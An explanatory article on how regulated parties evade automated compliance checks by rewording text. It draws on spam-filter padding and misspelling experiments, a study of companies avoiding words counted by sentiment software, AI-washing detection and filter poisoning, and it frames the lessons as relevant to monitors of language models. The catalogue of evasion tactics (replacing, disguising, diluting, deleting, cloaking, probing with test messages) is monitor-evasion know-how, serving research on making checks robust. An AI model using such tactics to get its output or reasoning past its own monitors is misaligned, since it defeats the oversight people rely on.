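# How regulated parties reword text to evade automated compliance checks, and what this predicts for monitors of language models

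## Automated compliance checks and how rewording defeats them

An automated compliance check is software that reads a text or a form and then passes it, blocks it or sends it to a person. Banks run such checks on payments, tax agencies on returns, and online platforms on listings, advertisements and chat messages, mainly because there is too much material for staff to read. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which regulates advertising in the United Kingdom, put more than 60 million advertisements through its monitoring software in 2025, according to its *Active Ad Monitoring system* page.

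A regulated party is anyone who has to satisfy a check, whether the rule comes from a state or a private company. A seller whose listing makes a false medical claim can comply by dropping the claim, or can keep it and change only the words that the software detects, which is evasive rewording. Spammers, web publishers, companies and taxpayers have all tried this, and efforts to stop them have left a long record. That record is now also useful to developers who run monitors, which are programs that check a language model's output or written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

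### From text to decision

A typical check extracts features from the text, meaning measurable properties such as the presence of a word or the form of a sender's address. It turns the features into a score, then handles the text according to whether the score is above or below a threshold.

SpamAssassin is an open-source spam filter, so anyone can read its tests. One sample test in its manual looks for digits mixed with letters in the sender's address. Another looks for text claiming compliance with a particular US Senate bill, which evidently appeared more often in spam than in legitimate mail. According to SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*, the program adds up the points for every test that an email matches and declares the email spam if the total reaches the required score. The developers call the default of 5.0 "quite aggressive", suggest 8.0 or 10.0 for an internet provider, and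 advise against automatically deleting anything that scores below about 15.0.

Other operators have people review the unclear cases. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) describes a version with two thresholds, in which software decides the clear cases at either end and a person reviews those in between. In one region of the paper's simulations, more human review adds very little accuracy. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a working system for finding low-quality content that passes items below the threshold and sends the rest to people. It never blocks anything by itself, and the items it passes remain open to spot checks. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes how commercial moderation services leave these choices to the customer. The service returns a set of scores for a comment, and the platform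 picks the threshold and the consequence, which might be deletion, an age barrier, a warning label or human review.

### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a compliant text that the check blocks, and a false negative is a violating text that it lets through. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but adds false negatives.

Which error is worse depends on the setting. For email, jmason.ie's *SpamAssassin 'required_score' Thresholds and Accuracy* treats a false positive as far worse than missed spam, since most people would rather see some spam than lose a real message. Auditors have the opposite priority. *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models* (Berger, Hillebrand and colleagues, 2025) tested older language models on whether passages in financial reports met accounting rules. The researchers' partners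 at the accounting firm PwC Germany wanted above all to avoid passing a non-compliant passage.

The position of the threshold also determines how small an edit is enough to evade the check. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examined harmful posts that the automated labelling on Bluesky, a social network, had missed. In 22 of them (61.1%), the classifier had detected the problem, but the score fell just short, between 0.55 and the threshold. Those posts were images, but the same reasoning applies to text, since a sentence that scores slightly above the threshold needs only a slight change to fall below it.

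### Four kinds of check

The simplest check compares a text with a list of words or names. Banks screen payments and customers for sanctions this way. *Sanctions Screening Guidance*, published by the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, defines screening as the comparison of one string of text with another. Fuzzy matching includes near misses in spelling or sound. A match produces only an alert, which staff then confirm or dismiss. The listed name is a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for the fact the bank cares about, and the two may not match closely. For example, some sanctions forbid only certain dealings with a company, and the bank cannot tell from the company's name on a payment which dealing the payment is for. The Wolfsberg Group concedes that screening can never catch everything, because people can alter a string of text in so many ways and "still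 convey the same meaning".

A statistical classifier replaces the hand-written list with weights that a program has learned from labelled examples. It handles varied wording better but often still relies on particular words. Hartmann and colleagues sent over five million queries to five commercial services in 2024 and found that the services frequently relied on the names of groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They missed hate speech without such words far more often. On a collection of explicit abuse, the Perspective API, from Google's sister company Jigsaw, missed 20.9% of the hateful texts and Amazon's service missed 8.1%. On a partly machine-written collection of implicit hate speech, which belittles a group without slurs, they missed 75.4% and 51.9%. On implicit examples from real people, they missed 55% and 25.1%. These collections contain different texts, so the gap is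 only suggestive evidence of what happens when a writer rewords a given sentence. Some of Perspective's misses were also due to its threshold, which could have been lower, since it flagged just 1.2% of the innocent texts in the partly machine-written collection.

Other checks compare the text with an outside record of the same facts, written by someone other than the regulated party. In the United States, employers and other payers report what they have paid on forms W-2 and 1099, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) matches those forms to tax returns by computer. According to the IRS's *Compliance presence*, the matching programme closed 987,460 cases in fiscal 2025 and added $5.9 billion in assessments, about $6,000 a case. If someone files no return, the agency can build one from the same forms, and it closed 592,773 cases under that programme. Rewording a return does not change what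 an employer has already reported, so it does not help a taxpayer evade the check on a line that an outside record covers.

Language models are the newest checkers, and they can respond to meaning, which a word list cannot. The ASA's *Pulse Report* (2025) describes a trial in which staff gave a model the UK rules on alcohol advertising and examples from past rulings, then ran about 6,000 advertisements through it. The model flagged "Gentle on the Waistline" as an unauthorised health claim, though the phrase contains no medical word, and the ASA's experts agreed. The experts judged about 40% of the flagged advertisements to be possible breaches, and the model caught about 65% of the advertisements with problems. A checker of this kind may still use a score and a threshold. *PinSieve*, for example, relies only on a number between 0 and 1, calculated from the relative weight its model gives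 to the answers "yes" and "no".

### A worked example

Suppose a marketplace screens its listings for two words. "Cure" adds 3 points to a listing's score, "guaranteed" adds 2, and the software blocks any listing that scores 4 or more. A seller has an ointment that does nothing for arthritis.

| Text of the listing | Score | Result | False claim present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Guaranteed cure for arthritis" | 5 | Blocked | Yes |
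| "Dependable remedy for arthritis" | 0 | Passed | Yes |
| "Herbal ointment, 50 ml" | 0 | Passed | No |
| "Not a cure. Delivery guaranteed by Friday" | 5 | Blocked | No |

A seller who changes "guaranteed cure" to "dependable remedy" makes the buyer the same promise but passes the check, deliberately producing a false negative. A seller who deletes the claim also passes, but no longer breaks the rule. Both listings score 0, so the score can't distinguish compliance from rewording. The marketplace could add "dependable" and "remedy" to its list, but sellers would switch to other synonyms, and every addition would catch more honest listings like the one that promises only prompt delivery.

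In the *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, hold marketers as responsible for the claims they imply as for the claims they state. They judge the whole advertisement, including its pictures and the product name, by the "net impression" it leaves on a reasonable consumer. In one of their examples, an advertisement says that an ointment called "Arthricure" "maintains joint health and mobility", and shows one photograph of an elderly woman with a walker and another of her dancing. Even without the name, the staff write, this likely amounts to a claim that the product dramatically improves arthritis. Softening the claim with "may" or "helps" is not enough. By that standard, "dependable remedy" needs the same scientific evidence as "guaranteed cure".

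A fall in the number of blocked listings is therefore poor evidence that sellers have become more honest. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (Xufeng He, 2026) simulates this gap between conduct and measurement with 80 artificial firms that learn by trial and error how close to a legal limit to operate. Each firm has a true level of risky conduct, *r*, and the regulator receives a noisy signal of it. The simulation calculates the share of firms just inside the limit θ (0 ≤ θ − *r* ≤ 0.045), first from true conduct and then from the signal. Replacing vague rules with machine-readable ones raised the share in the signal from 0.281 to 0.403. The share in true conduct rose from 0.367 to 0.411, a little over a third as much. The firms and their payoffs are invented, so these figures illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates for any real industry. In the model, the most useful defence against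 gaming was a rough, delayed measure of the harm consumers suffered. Removing it from the regulator's anti-gaming measures raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, whereas removing the random variation in audits raised it only to 0.179.

### Ways of changing the text

The documented cases come down to six operations: replacing, disguising, diluting or deleting words, showing the checker another text, and moving the falsehood elsewhere.

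Replacing swaps a word that scores for one that does not, as in "dependable remedy". Disguising changes a word's form but keeps it recognisable to a human reader, so software looking for the exact string finds no match. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) found that most of the profanity still visible to players on the gaming platform used altered spellings, abbreviations or substitutes.

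Diluting keeps the offending words and adds innocuous ones to lower the total score. It works only where some features lower the score. SpamAssassin's tests can subtract points, and naive Bayes filters, which combine the evidence of many words in a message, have the same weakness. If the marketplace deducted 2 points for "consult your doctor", adding that phrase would bring the guaranteed cure's score down to 3, and it would pass.

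A party can delete the word that would trigger the check and carry on with the conduct. If a clerk strips a sanctioned country's name from a transfer, the money still goes there. The Wolfsberg Group tells banks to watch for points in a transaction where someone could change or remove information to undermine screening. The clerk's deletion looks just like an honest seller's deletion of a false claim, but the seller's deletion ends the breach because the claim itself was the breach.

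A business can also show the checker a different text from the one customers see, a practice that search engines call cloaking. *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law* (2026), an interview study of people who enforce rules against deceptive website design, notes that some businesses may block visits from government network addresses or write code that is hard for software to parse. Regulated parties can also move a falsehood to a place the check does not cover. A seller can move a false claim from the listing to a leaflet in the parcel, and a taxpayer can misstate a deduction that nobody else reports instead of wages, which the employer reports.

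A regulated party needs feedback to learn which edits work, and can get it from the check's past decisions, published rules or a leak. Some operators provide a lot of this feedback themselves. SpamAssassin publishes its tests and their points. Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* reports that by the end of 2025 Google was reviewing most of one common type of search advertisement instantly and blocking harmful ones at submission. Instant review protects the public sooner, but it also gives rejected advertisers immediate feedback.

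### Law, platform policy and lawful tailoring

Evasive rewording can be a crime, a breach of a platform's terms or just a nuisance, depending on the rule behind the check. Tax and sanctions rules are law, and so is the ban on deceptive advertising that the FTC enforces, although the FTC's staff guidance has no legal force of its own. Google's advertising policies and Roblox's chat rules are the terms of private companies. An advertiser who breaks them may lose an account, and a player may have a message blocked, even if they have broken no statute. A spam threshold is only a setting that someone chose for a mail server.

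Tailoring a text to a machine reader can also be lawful. Some governments are interested in publishing legal obligations in machine-readable form, known as Rules-as-Code, partly because, as He notes, firms and officials could then test compliance earlier. Writers may also have to reword a text to escape a false positive. Hartmann and colleagues found that moderation services wrongly flagged counter-speech, which often echoes hateful language to oppose it. Someone who changes a word to get such a reply published is making the same kind of edit as the ointment seller, even though the reply broke no rule.

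## Replacing the words a program counts as negative in company filings

Companies whose shares trade on US exchanges must file annual and quarterly reports, the 10-K and 10-Q, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Many investment funds analyze these reports with software, and one of the simplest techniques is to score reports by counting their negative words. In 2011 the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of negative words for such programs to count. Anyone drafting a report could then look up which words would lower its score.

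*How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) examined how companies responded, using more than 300,000 reports from 2004 to 2016. The programs reading the reports in this study are mostly run by investors. They don't block reports, and a company breaks no rule by writing that sales "were lower" instead of "declined". The study therefore shows companies adapting to software rather than evading a regulator, but it is useful here because it follows thousands of companies before and after the word list came out.

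### Finding the machine readers

The SEC publishes company reports in a public database, EDGAR, and has released its download logs for January 2003 to June 2017. Cao and colleagues classed an IP address as a machine if it downloaded the reports of more than 50 companies in one day or if the logs identified it as a web crawler. They counted downloads in the first seven days after a report appeared. Machine downloads of 10-Ks and 10-Qs rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, and their share of all downloads rose from 39% to 78%.

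A company can't know who will download its next report, but it can guess from past downloads. The researchers therefore measured a company's expected machine readership as the logarithm of the average number of machine downloads of its reports over the previous four quarters. Because the measure uses only earlier downloads, a report's wording can't affect its own readership figure.

The researchers call their count an upper bound, since a machine can download a report without analysing it. They traced the heaviest traffic to specific investors, and five of the top ten were quantitative hedge funds, led by Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma. However, the top 20 investors made only about 2.5 million downloads between 2004 and 2016, so most of the machine traffic remains unidentified. Trading data give better evidence that some of the machines analysed the reports. When expected machine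 downloads were one standard deviation higher, the first trade in the profitable direction came 13 to 22 seconds sooner after a report's release.

Companies with more machine readers also produced reports that software could process more easily. The study measured machine readability by averaging five features: how easily a program can separate tables from text, extract numbers, and interpret the layout of a table, whether the report is complete without separate exhibits, and how many of its characters are standard. An increase of one standard deviation in expected machine downloads was associated with an increase of up to 0.24 standard deviations in machine readability. Other downloads, presumably by people, showed no such relationship. Clean formatting doesn't hide anything, and the SEC required some of it when it phased in a machine-readable format for financial statements between 2009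 and 2011.

Formatting matters to the question of wording because it changes how much a favourable tone is worth. Cao and colleagues set this out in a model in which a company chooses how far to slant its tone, and a program trades on what it reads. The best slant for the company is

*a* = *kV* / (4*c*(*V* + *N*))

where *k* is how much managers gain from a higher share price, *c* is the cost of slanting (lawsuits and lost reputation), *V* is the uncertainty about the company's value and *N* is the noise in the program's reading. With *k* = 4, *c* = 1 and *V* = 1, cutting the noise from 1 to 0 doubles the best slant from 0.5 to 1. A program that reads more accurately trades more heavily on what it reads, including the slant. The model assumes that the trader does not fully correct for slanting, as a sophisticated fund might learn to do.

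### What changed after 2011

Before 2011, researchers who counted negative words mostly used a psychological dictionary from Harvard, written for general English. According to Loughran and McDonald, almost three-quarters of its negative words, such as "liability", are not normally negative in a financial report. They made a list specific to finance, which became the leading one for software that scores financial text.

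The publication works as a natural experiment, an outside event that changes one thing at a known time. If companies write with machines in mind, those with many machine readers should have cut the words on the new list more than those with few. Their use of words on the Harvard list should not have fallen in the same way. Cao and colleagues tested this with a regression of the form

negative words (%) = *b* × (machine downloads × after 2011) + *d* × machine downloads + company characteristics + company effect + year effect

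The coefficient *b* gives the extra change after 2011 among companies with more machine readers. The year effect removes any change that all companies shared, and the company effect removes lasting differences between companies. A second version replaces the company effect with an industry effect. The researchers left out reports from 2011.

The table converts their coefficients into words per 1,000, for one standard deviation more in expected machine downloads.

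| Word list | Average per 1,000 words | Extra change after 2011, with industry effects | Extra change after 2011, with company effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loughran-McDonald negative | 16.3 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Harvard negative | 40.4 | +0.2 (not statistically significant) | +0.5 |

The drop is about one word in 1,000, or 5% to 7% of the negative words in an average report. The effect was usually smaller, because a standard deviation is a very big difference in downloads. Most of the variation in downloads comes from traffic growing over the years. Year, industry, size and other company characteristics together explain more than 92% of the variation. For two otherwise similar companies in the same year, the coefficients imply a typical difference of only two or three negative words in 10,000.

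The coefficients show that use of words from the Loughran-McDonald list fell and use of words from the Harvard list rose slightly, as one would expect if writers were avoiding the words that software had begun to count. The paper's discussion of these results suggests the reverse, that managers used Loughran-McDonald words in place of Harvard synonyms. The study counts words across whole reports and does not match old sentences to new ones, so it can't show whether a company replaced "declined" with a milder phrase or dropped the sentence.

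Among words on the Loughran-McDonald list but not the Harvard one, "restatement", "declined", "misstatement", "closure" and "late" had the largest percentage drops in use between 2004–2010 and 2012–2016. The ten largest drops ranged from 10% to 35%. This comparison covers all companies, whether or not machines read their reports, and the earlier period includes the financial crisis, so companies may have written "closure" less often later because they were closing fewer plants.

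### Better news or a change of style

If companies with many machine readers recovered faster than the rest, the recovery could produce the same pattern as rewording. This is plausible because these companies tend to be larger and more heavily traded. Comparison with the Harvard list would rule it out if bad news raised both counts equally, but the study's appendix suggests that it doesn't. In comparisons within an industry, a misstatement identified by the SEC raised the Loughran-McDonald count relative to the Harvard count by 1.7 words per 1,000, and a bankruptcy raised it by 1.8. With company effects, the increases were smaller and statistically uncertain. Fewer misstatements and bankruptcies would therefore lower the Loughran-McDonald count relative to the Harvard count even if no company reworded its filings.

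Cao and colleagues address this by adjusting for the news directly. When they add misstatements, bankruptcies and forced departures of chief executives to the regression, the coefficient on the difference between the two counts barely changes, from −0.079 to −0.078. The regression also controls for profitability, sales growth and share returns. Better news is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though smaller setbacks, such as a lost contract, could still explain part of it.

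The Harvard list is more useful as evidence against the idea that companies simply became more cheerful. That should have reduced negative words on both lists, but the Harvard words did not fall. All companies were using fewer negative words over time, but the year effect removes that shared trend. The companies with the most and the fewest machine downloads also followed similar trends until 2011 and diverged only afterwards. The 2011 cutoff is slightly imprecise because Loughran and McDonald had posted a draft in 2009.

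The possibility that companies were writing for people is harder to rule out. The 2011 article that supplied software with the word list also showed that share prices responded less favourably to reports containing more of these words. A manager who had never thought about machines could have read that and told the drafting team to avoid the words. The link with machine downloads counts against this explanation, but big companies with sophisticated investors probably also have better-informed advisers.

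Other results are better explained by deliberate rewording than by good news. Loughran and McDonald had also published lists of litigation words, uncertainty words, strong modal words such as "must", and weak modal words such as "could". After 2011, companies with more machine readers used fewer words from all of these lists. An improving business might explain the drop in litigation words, but it hardly explains a drop in both strong and weak modal words.

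The fall in Loughran-McDonald words relative to Harvard words also varied with what companies stood to gain or lose. It was about a third larger among the 25% of companies that most needed outside finance than among the rest, though the evidence is weak because chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time. In the 25% of industries most exposed to lawsuits, the fall was 40% smaller, a difference that chance would produce less than 3% of the time. Cao and colleagues interpret this as legal risk restraining companies' choice of words. If that is right, liability for misleading statements limits rewording even when the software used to analyze the report can't detect it.

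The list may also have become less useful to investors. The researchers found that the negative-word count predicted share returns less well after 2011, as would happen if companies had learned to manage the count. They note that published trading signals often weaken anyway because other investors start using them. Either way, publishing the list let companies check for free how software would score their filings. Tax agencies face the same concern when they decide whether to publish their audit rules.

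### A second test with BERT

Results from a single word list may not generalize, so Cao and colleagues repeated the analysis with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT uses word order and context, so swapping one word is less likely to change how it classifies a sentence. The researchers measured the share of sentences that BERT classified as negative in the section of the annual report where management discusses its results.

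The SEC had stopped releasing download logs by then, so the study used two other measures of machine readership. One was the share of a company's stock held by investment firms that had advertised jobs in AI. The other was the supply of information technology graduates in the states where the company's investors had their headquarters. On both measures, negative sentences fell more after 2018 at companies with more machine readership.

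This test is much weaker than the one around the word list. The data end in 2019 and leave out 2018, so the "after" period is a single year. The test has no comparison like the Harvard list, so better news or a general change of style could also explain the result. The researchers also scored the sentences with a finance-trained version of BERT from a 2020 paper, which companies could hardly have used to test their 2019 drafts. The companies may have used other software, or they may just have written more positively.

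Most direct evidence of what managers intended is anecdotal. Luke Ellis, the head of the hedge fund Man Group, took coaching to avoid words and phrases that trading algorithms might pick up. Cao and colleagues also cite reports that investor relations departments run draft disclosures through software before releasing them, and that more executives are paying for help with how they sound on calls with investors. In the study's recordings of 43,462 such calls, software rated managers' voices as more positive at companies with more machine readers.

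### Writing for language models

Investors now analyse filings with AI models, which are far more capable than word lists. According to Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026), some companies are drafting reports so that these models will be more likely to miss or play down unwelcome information. The article doesn't name any of these companies or estimate how many there are. Its most concrete example is a class taught by Bradford Levy at the University of Chicago, in which students try to get a more favourable response from a model by reordering the paragraphs and sections of a 10-K without rewriting them. This can work because some models are less likely to attend to material in the middle of a long document. Other students then try to undo the bias. Word lists did not have this weakness, because reordering a filing doesn't change its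 word count.

Tone still matters. *Bloated Disclosures* (2023) found that ChatGPT's summaries exaggerated the tone of the original documents, whether positive or negative. If current models do the same, a small slant in the original will look larger to an investor who reads only the summary.

Keren Bar-Hava of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem tried to measure how much companies now write for machines. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As* describes the study, which covers 80 management discussions that 20 large US companies published between 2021 and 2024. Bar-Hava had ChatGPT and Gemini score each discussion from 0 to 5 for features that suit software, such as structured formatting and an impersonal tone, and again for signs of manipulation, such as vague promises. The scores for machine-friendly writing rose steadily, and by 2024 more than 60% of the companies scored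 high on both.

60% of 20 companies is only 12. The two models' scores largely agreed, but both models had the same instructions, so this doesn't show that the scores measure what Bar-Hava intended. A company might choose structured formatting for human readers too. Bar-Hava also found higher manipulation scores at companies with weak finances, but upbeat language despite poor results counted toward the score, so part of that relationship comes from how the score was defined.

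Some companies may be responding to AI readers by saying less. Bertomeu's *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* studies the forecasts that managers can choose to publish about their own companies' results. In its model, an AI system asked for a forecast that doesn't exist may invent one, which can make a silent company look like one that published good news. Investors who know this also give less weight to genuine forecasts. Both effects make silence more attractive. In the model, only companies with better-than-average news publish it if AI does all the reading, but some with below-average news also publish if all the readers are human.

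To check that the problem was real, the study tested GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, on the earnings forecasts of 100 companies, 100 times each. The model gave wrong answers 61.5% of the time for companies that had issued no forecast and 23.3% for companies that had issued one. The main test compared how often companies issued forecasts before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Companies covered by analysts with technical backgrounds, who were more likely to use AI, reduced their forecasting relative to other companies by 19.8% of the average rate.

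That is a large fall, and it began a quarter after the launch, with no earlier difference between the groups. The cause is less certain. Companies that attract technically trained analysts may be the ones whose business AI disrupted most, and managers facing that much uncertainty would publish fewer forecasts regardless of who was reading them. Bertomeu acknowledges this. The study's data also stop at the end of 2023, and its theory predicts that companies would disclose more if AI systems made up less information. Whatever the cause, any automated check will struggle with a missing forecast because there is no text to score.

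### Exaggerated claims about AI

A company can also add words that investors reward. The SEC has warned companies against "AI washing", or overstating their AI capabilities. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Firms Disclose About Their Use of AI* (2024) links the practice to a rise in investor class actions. Unlike avoiding the word "declined", overstating AI capabilities can mislead investors about a fact, as the ointment seller's claim misleads buyers.

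Counting mentions of AI is a poor way to find such claims. In *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, Karasan (2026) analysed 26,279 passages about AI in the filings of companies that had belonged to the S&P 500. Between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, the number of passages per filing grew 6.3-fold, but passages reporting that the company was using AI grew only 3.3-fold, so their share of all passages fell from 25.76% to 13.45%. Most of the growth was in general or unclear statements, and the share describing plans barely changed.

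This does not show that the companies were exaggerating. The other passages include warnings about the risks of AI, which investors may want, and Karasan did not check whether the reported uses were real. Cao, Liu and colleagues, in *Determinants and Information Content of Voluntary Artificial Intelligence Disclosure*, also found that companies' statements about AI in annual reports were closely related to their job advertisements for AI staff, which is some evidence that the statements reflect what companies do.

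Karasan's study also shows why researchers should check a language model's scoring against human judgement. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, first classified the passages, and an audit of 1,000 passages found that it had caught only 56.6% of those reporting actual use. Karasan used the audit to correct the totals. Bar-Hava's summary mentions no comparable check.

Detecting exaggeration requires evidence from outside the text. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (Wen and Guo, 2026) describes a system that extracts specific claims about AI from the reports of companies listed in mainland China and compares them with each company's images and videos. The system then examines patents, job advertisements, research spending and purchases of computing equipment. In one case, a manufacturer claimed that AI inspected the output of all its production lines, but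 its video showed a person doing the inspection, and it had no AI patents or AI job openings.

The paper measures accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A model that read only text scored 0.657. Adding images, video and the claim-by-claim comparison raised the score to 0.818, and adding the patent, hiring and spending data brought it to 0.882. These scores probably overstate the system's accuracy, because the test set was built by first picking out companies that talked a lot about AI and invested little in it, and the system reads the same kind of investment data. A fairer test uses 1,247 cases, each covering one company in one quarter, in which China's securities regulator had confirmed violations. The full system caught 89.1% of them and the text-only model caught 71.8%.

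Wen and Guo also considered how companies might try to evade the system by adding diagrams that match their claims, filing worthless patents or advertising jobs they don't intend to fill. They report that adding diagrams alone did not get confirmed offenders past the system. They argue that fake patents and job advertisements are harder to use because the system checks how often later patents cite a filing and how specific the advertised skills are, but they give no detection rates for these tactics. Companies write their own patent applications and job advertisements, so neither is fully an outside record, though citations come closer because other inventors can supply them.

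## Disguising and diluting words in spam email

Researchers can study evasion more directly in spam than in company filings, because they can run the same message through a filter before and after an edit. Much of this work dates from 2004 to 2008, when naive Bayes was the most popular spam filter. By then, spammers had begun to misspell words common in spam and to pad their messages with words common in legitimate email.

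### How a filter adds up words

A naive Bayes filter learns from messages that people have labelled as spam or legitimate. It compares how often each word occurs in the two groups and adds up the results for the words in a new message:

score = log(P(spam) / P(legitimate)) + Σ log(P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate))

The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Each other term is the weight of one word, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold.

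Suppose "refinance" is eight times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. Its weight is log 8, or about 2.08. A word that is twice as common in legitimate mail weighs log ½, or about −0.69, so adding three such words cancels the weight of "refinance" while leaving the offer readable. The method is called "naive" because it treats each word as independent evidence. It counts fifty unrelated words as fifty separate signs that a message is legitimate, even if nobody would write them all in one message.

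Most words weigh little, so padding usually takes many of them. If a message is 1 point above the threshold and each innocent word weighs −0.02, adding 50 of them lowers the score by 1 and the message passes. Those numbers are realistic. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek scaled the weights in their filters so that half of the blocked spam was within 1 point of the threshold. On that scale, the average innocent word in their naive Bayes filter weighed −0.024.

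### Misspelled words

When filters learned that "Viagra" occurred mostly in spam, spammers began writing "vi@gra". A filter treats the altered spelling as a new word that it has no data on. *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (Wittel and Wu, 2004) lists similar tricks, such as splitting words with spaces and encoding the text.

They also explained that the simpler tricks usually failed because most of the text they left in a message never occurs in legitimate mail. A pharmacist might write "Viagra" to a customer, but hardly anyone except a spammer writes "vi@gra". Once the filter has learned from a few labelled examples, the misspelling is stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling was. Padding is harder to counter this way because the added words also occur in legitimate mail.

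### The value of feedback

Lowd and Meek measured how much padding a spammer would need to get a message past a filter, with and without the chance to test messages on it. They trained two filters, one naive Bayes and one maximum entropy, on about 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and tested them on 10,000 messages from the first week of May 2004. Both filters add up word weights, but the maximum entropy filter chooses its weights jointly to separate the labelled messages as well as possible.

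The researchers set both filters to block 10% of mail labelled legitimate. This rate is high, but some of the blocked messages were spam that users had mislabelled. At 5%, the filters were easier to evade.

The table gives the number of added words that would get half of the blocked spam through.

| Sender's feedback | Test messages sent | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
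|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 112 | 149 |
| Some | About 3,100 to 4,300 | 59 | 20 |
| Extensive | About 62,000 to 69,000 | 29 | 9 |

Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers were already using them as padding. Words common in everyday English worked, but the sender usually needed more than 1,000 of them. The figures of 112 and 149 are for words more common in ordinary writing than in a collection of spam.

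Those two figures overstate how well a spammer can do without feedback, because they come from different word lists and the spammer couldn't know which to use. The list that needed 112 words against naive Bayes needed 735 against maximum entropy. The list that needed 149 words against maximum entropy needed 257 against naive Bayes.

Feedback from more than 60,000 test messages cut the padding needed to about a quarter for naive Bayes and about a sixteenth for maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek thought that sending even 100,000 test messages would be reasonable to get 10 million emails past a filter, but that 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

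The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less ordinary spam than naive Bayes, but it was much easier to evade when the sender had feedback from the filter. It relied heavily on a few words. Its strongest indicator of legitimate mail had a weight of −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes, so adding that one word gave more than half the score reduction a typical blocked message needed to get through. Training the filter to use smaller weights forced the sender to add 60% to 100% more words, though still fewer than naive Bayes required. A filter's accuracy on unaltered messages is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work once senders adapt.

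### Retraining and its cost

Lowd and Meek found only one effective defence, which was frequent retraining. In a preliminary experiment, they padded each spam message with words found through feedback until it passed the filter or they had added 100 words. With this padding, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63% to 87% less spam, depending on the word list, and the maximum entropy filter blocked more than 99% less. They then retrained both filters on examples that included padded spam. When tested on new messages with the same kind of padding, the retrained filters blocked about as much spam as the original filters had blocked before any padding.

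However, the new messages drew their padding from the same lists of 1,000 words. The experiment shows that a filter can learn to ignore a list it has seen, but not how quickly a spammer could find another. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists.

*A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) reports that Steve Webb and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2005, using four filters and about a million messages. The filters were up to 98% accurate on ordinary mail but 50% to 75% accurate on spam mixed with passages from legitimate messages. Training the filters on such mixtures improved the results.

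Jorgensen and colleagues proposed a filter that divides each message into parts, scores the parts separately and treats the whole message as spam if any part looks like spam. Innocent words in one part then can't cancel incriminating words in another. This filter withstood padding better than filters that scored whole messages. A spammer might still get past its simplest version, which cuts each message in half, by spreading the padding across both halves.

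Retraining also gives spammers a way to influence the filter, since they write some of the examples it learns from. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues filled messages with ordinary vocabulary and trained SpamBayes, an open-source filter, on them as spam. The filter then began to misclassify legitimate mail containing the same words. Adding 101 of these messages to a training set of 10,000 caused so many false positives that most users would have gained nothing from keeping the filter.

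The messages were so long that when they made up 2% of the training set, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail. An operator could probably notice that. Nelson and colleagues also reduced the damage substantially by testing how each message affected the filter's accuracy before training on it. Operators who retrain a check on examples that evaded it need a similar safeguard, because the people they are trying to catch wrote those examples.

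### Whether padding worked in practice

*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) pointed out that vendors' views on padding matched the products they sold. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, said that added words could defeat Bayesian filters, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said that added words had little effect.

Paul Graham, a programmer who helped popularise Bayesian filtering, argued that the most innocent words are different for every recipient. They include friends' names and vocabulary from the recipient's job, which a spammer has no way to find out. This argument is good when applied to a filter trained on one person's mail, but much weaker for a shared filter like the ones Lowd and Meek built from Hotmail data, because a spammer can use the same word list against every user.

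The experiments gave mixed results. In Graham-Cumming's test, only 0.04% of spam padded with random words got through. With feedback, Graham-Cumming found words that worked, but only after sending 10,000 messages to a single user. Wittel and Wu made 1,000 versions of one short spam message, each with 100 common English words added. One filter, SpamBayes, classified 943 as legitimate and was unsure about the other 57, while another, CRM114, caught all 1,000. Critics objected that the messages had very little header information, which most filters also use.

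Graham-Cumming concluded that attacks on Bayesian filters were real "but either impractical or defeatable". Graham-Cumming worked on POPFile, another Bayesian filter, and so also had a stake in the answer. None of these experiments measured how much padded spam reached real inboxes. Padding was common, but that is weak evidence that it worked, since adding words to a message takes a spammer almost no effort.

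### Evidence about the sender

Email providers came to rely more on facts about the sender, which rewording a message doesn't change. In *The War Against Spam* (about 2007), Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen reported that Gmail kept a record of how much spam came from each network address and domain, based on automatic classification and on users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". Gmail turned this record into a reputation score and immediately labelled mail from the worst senders as spam. By 2009, most large service providers used reputation in some form, according to Dark Reading's *MAAWG explains messaging reputation assessment* (2009).

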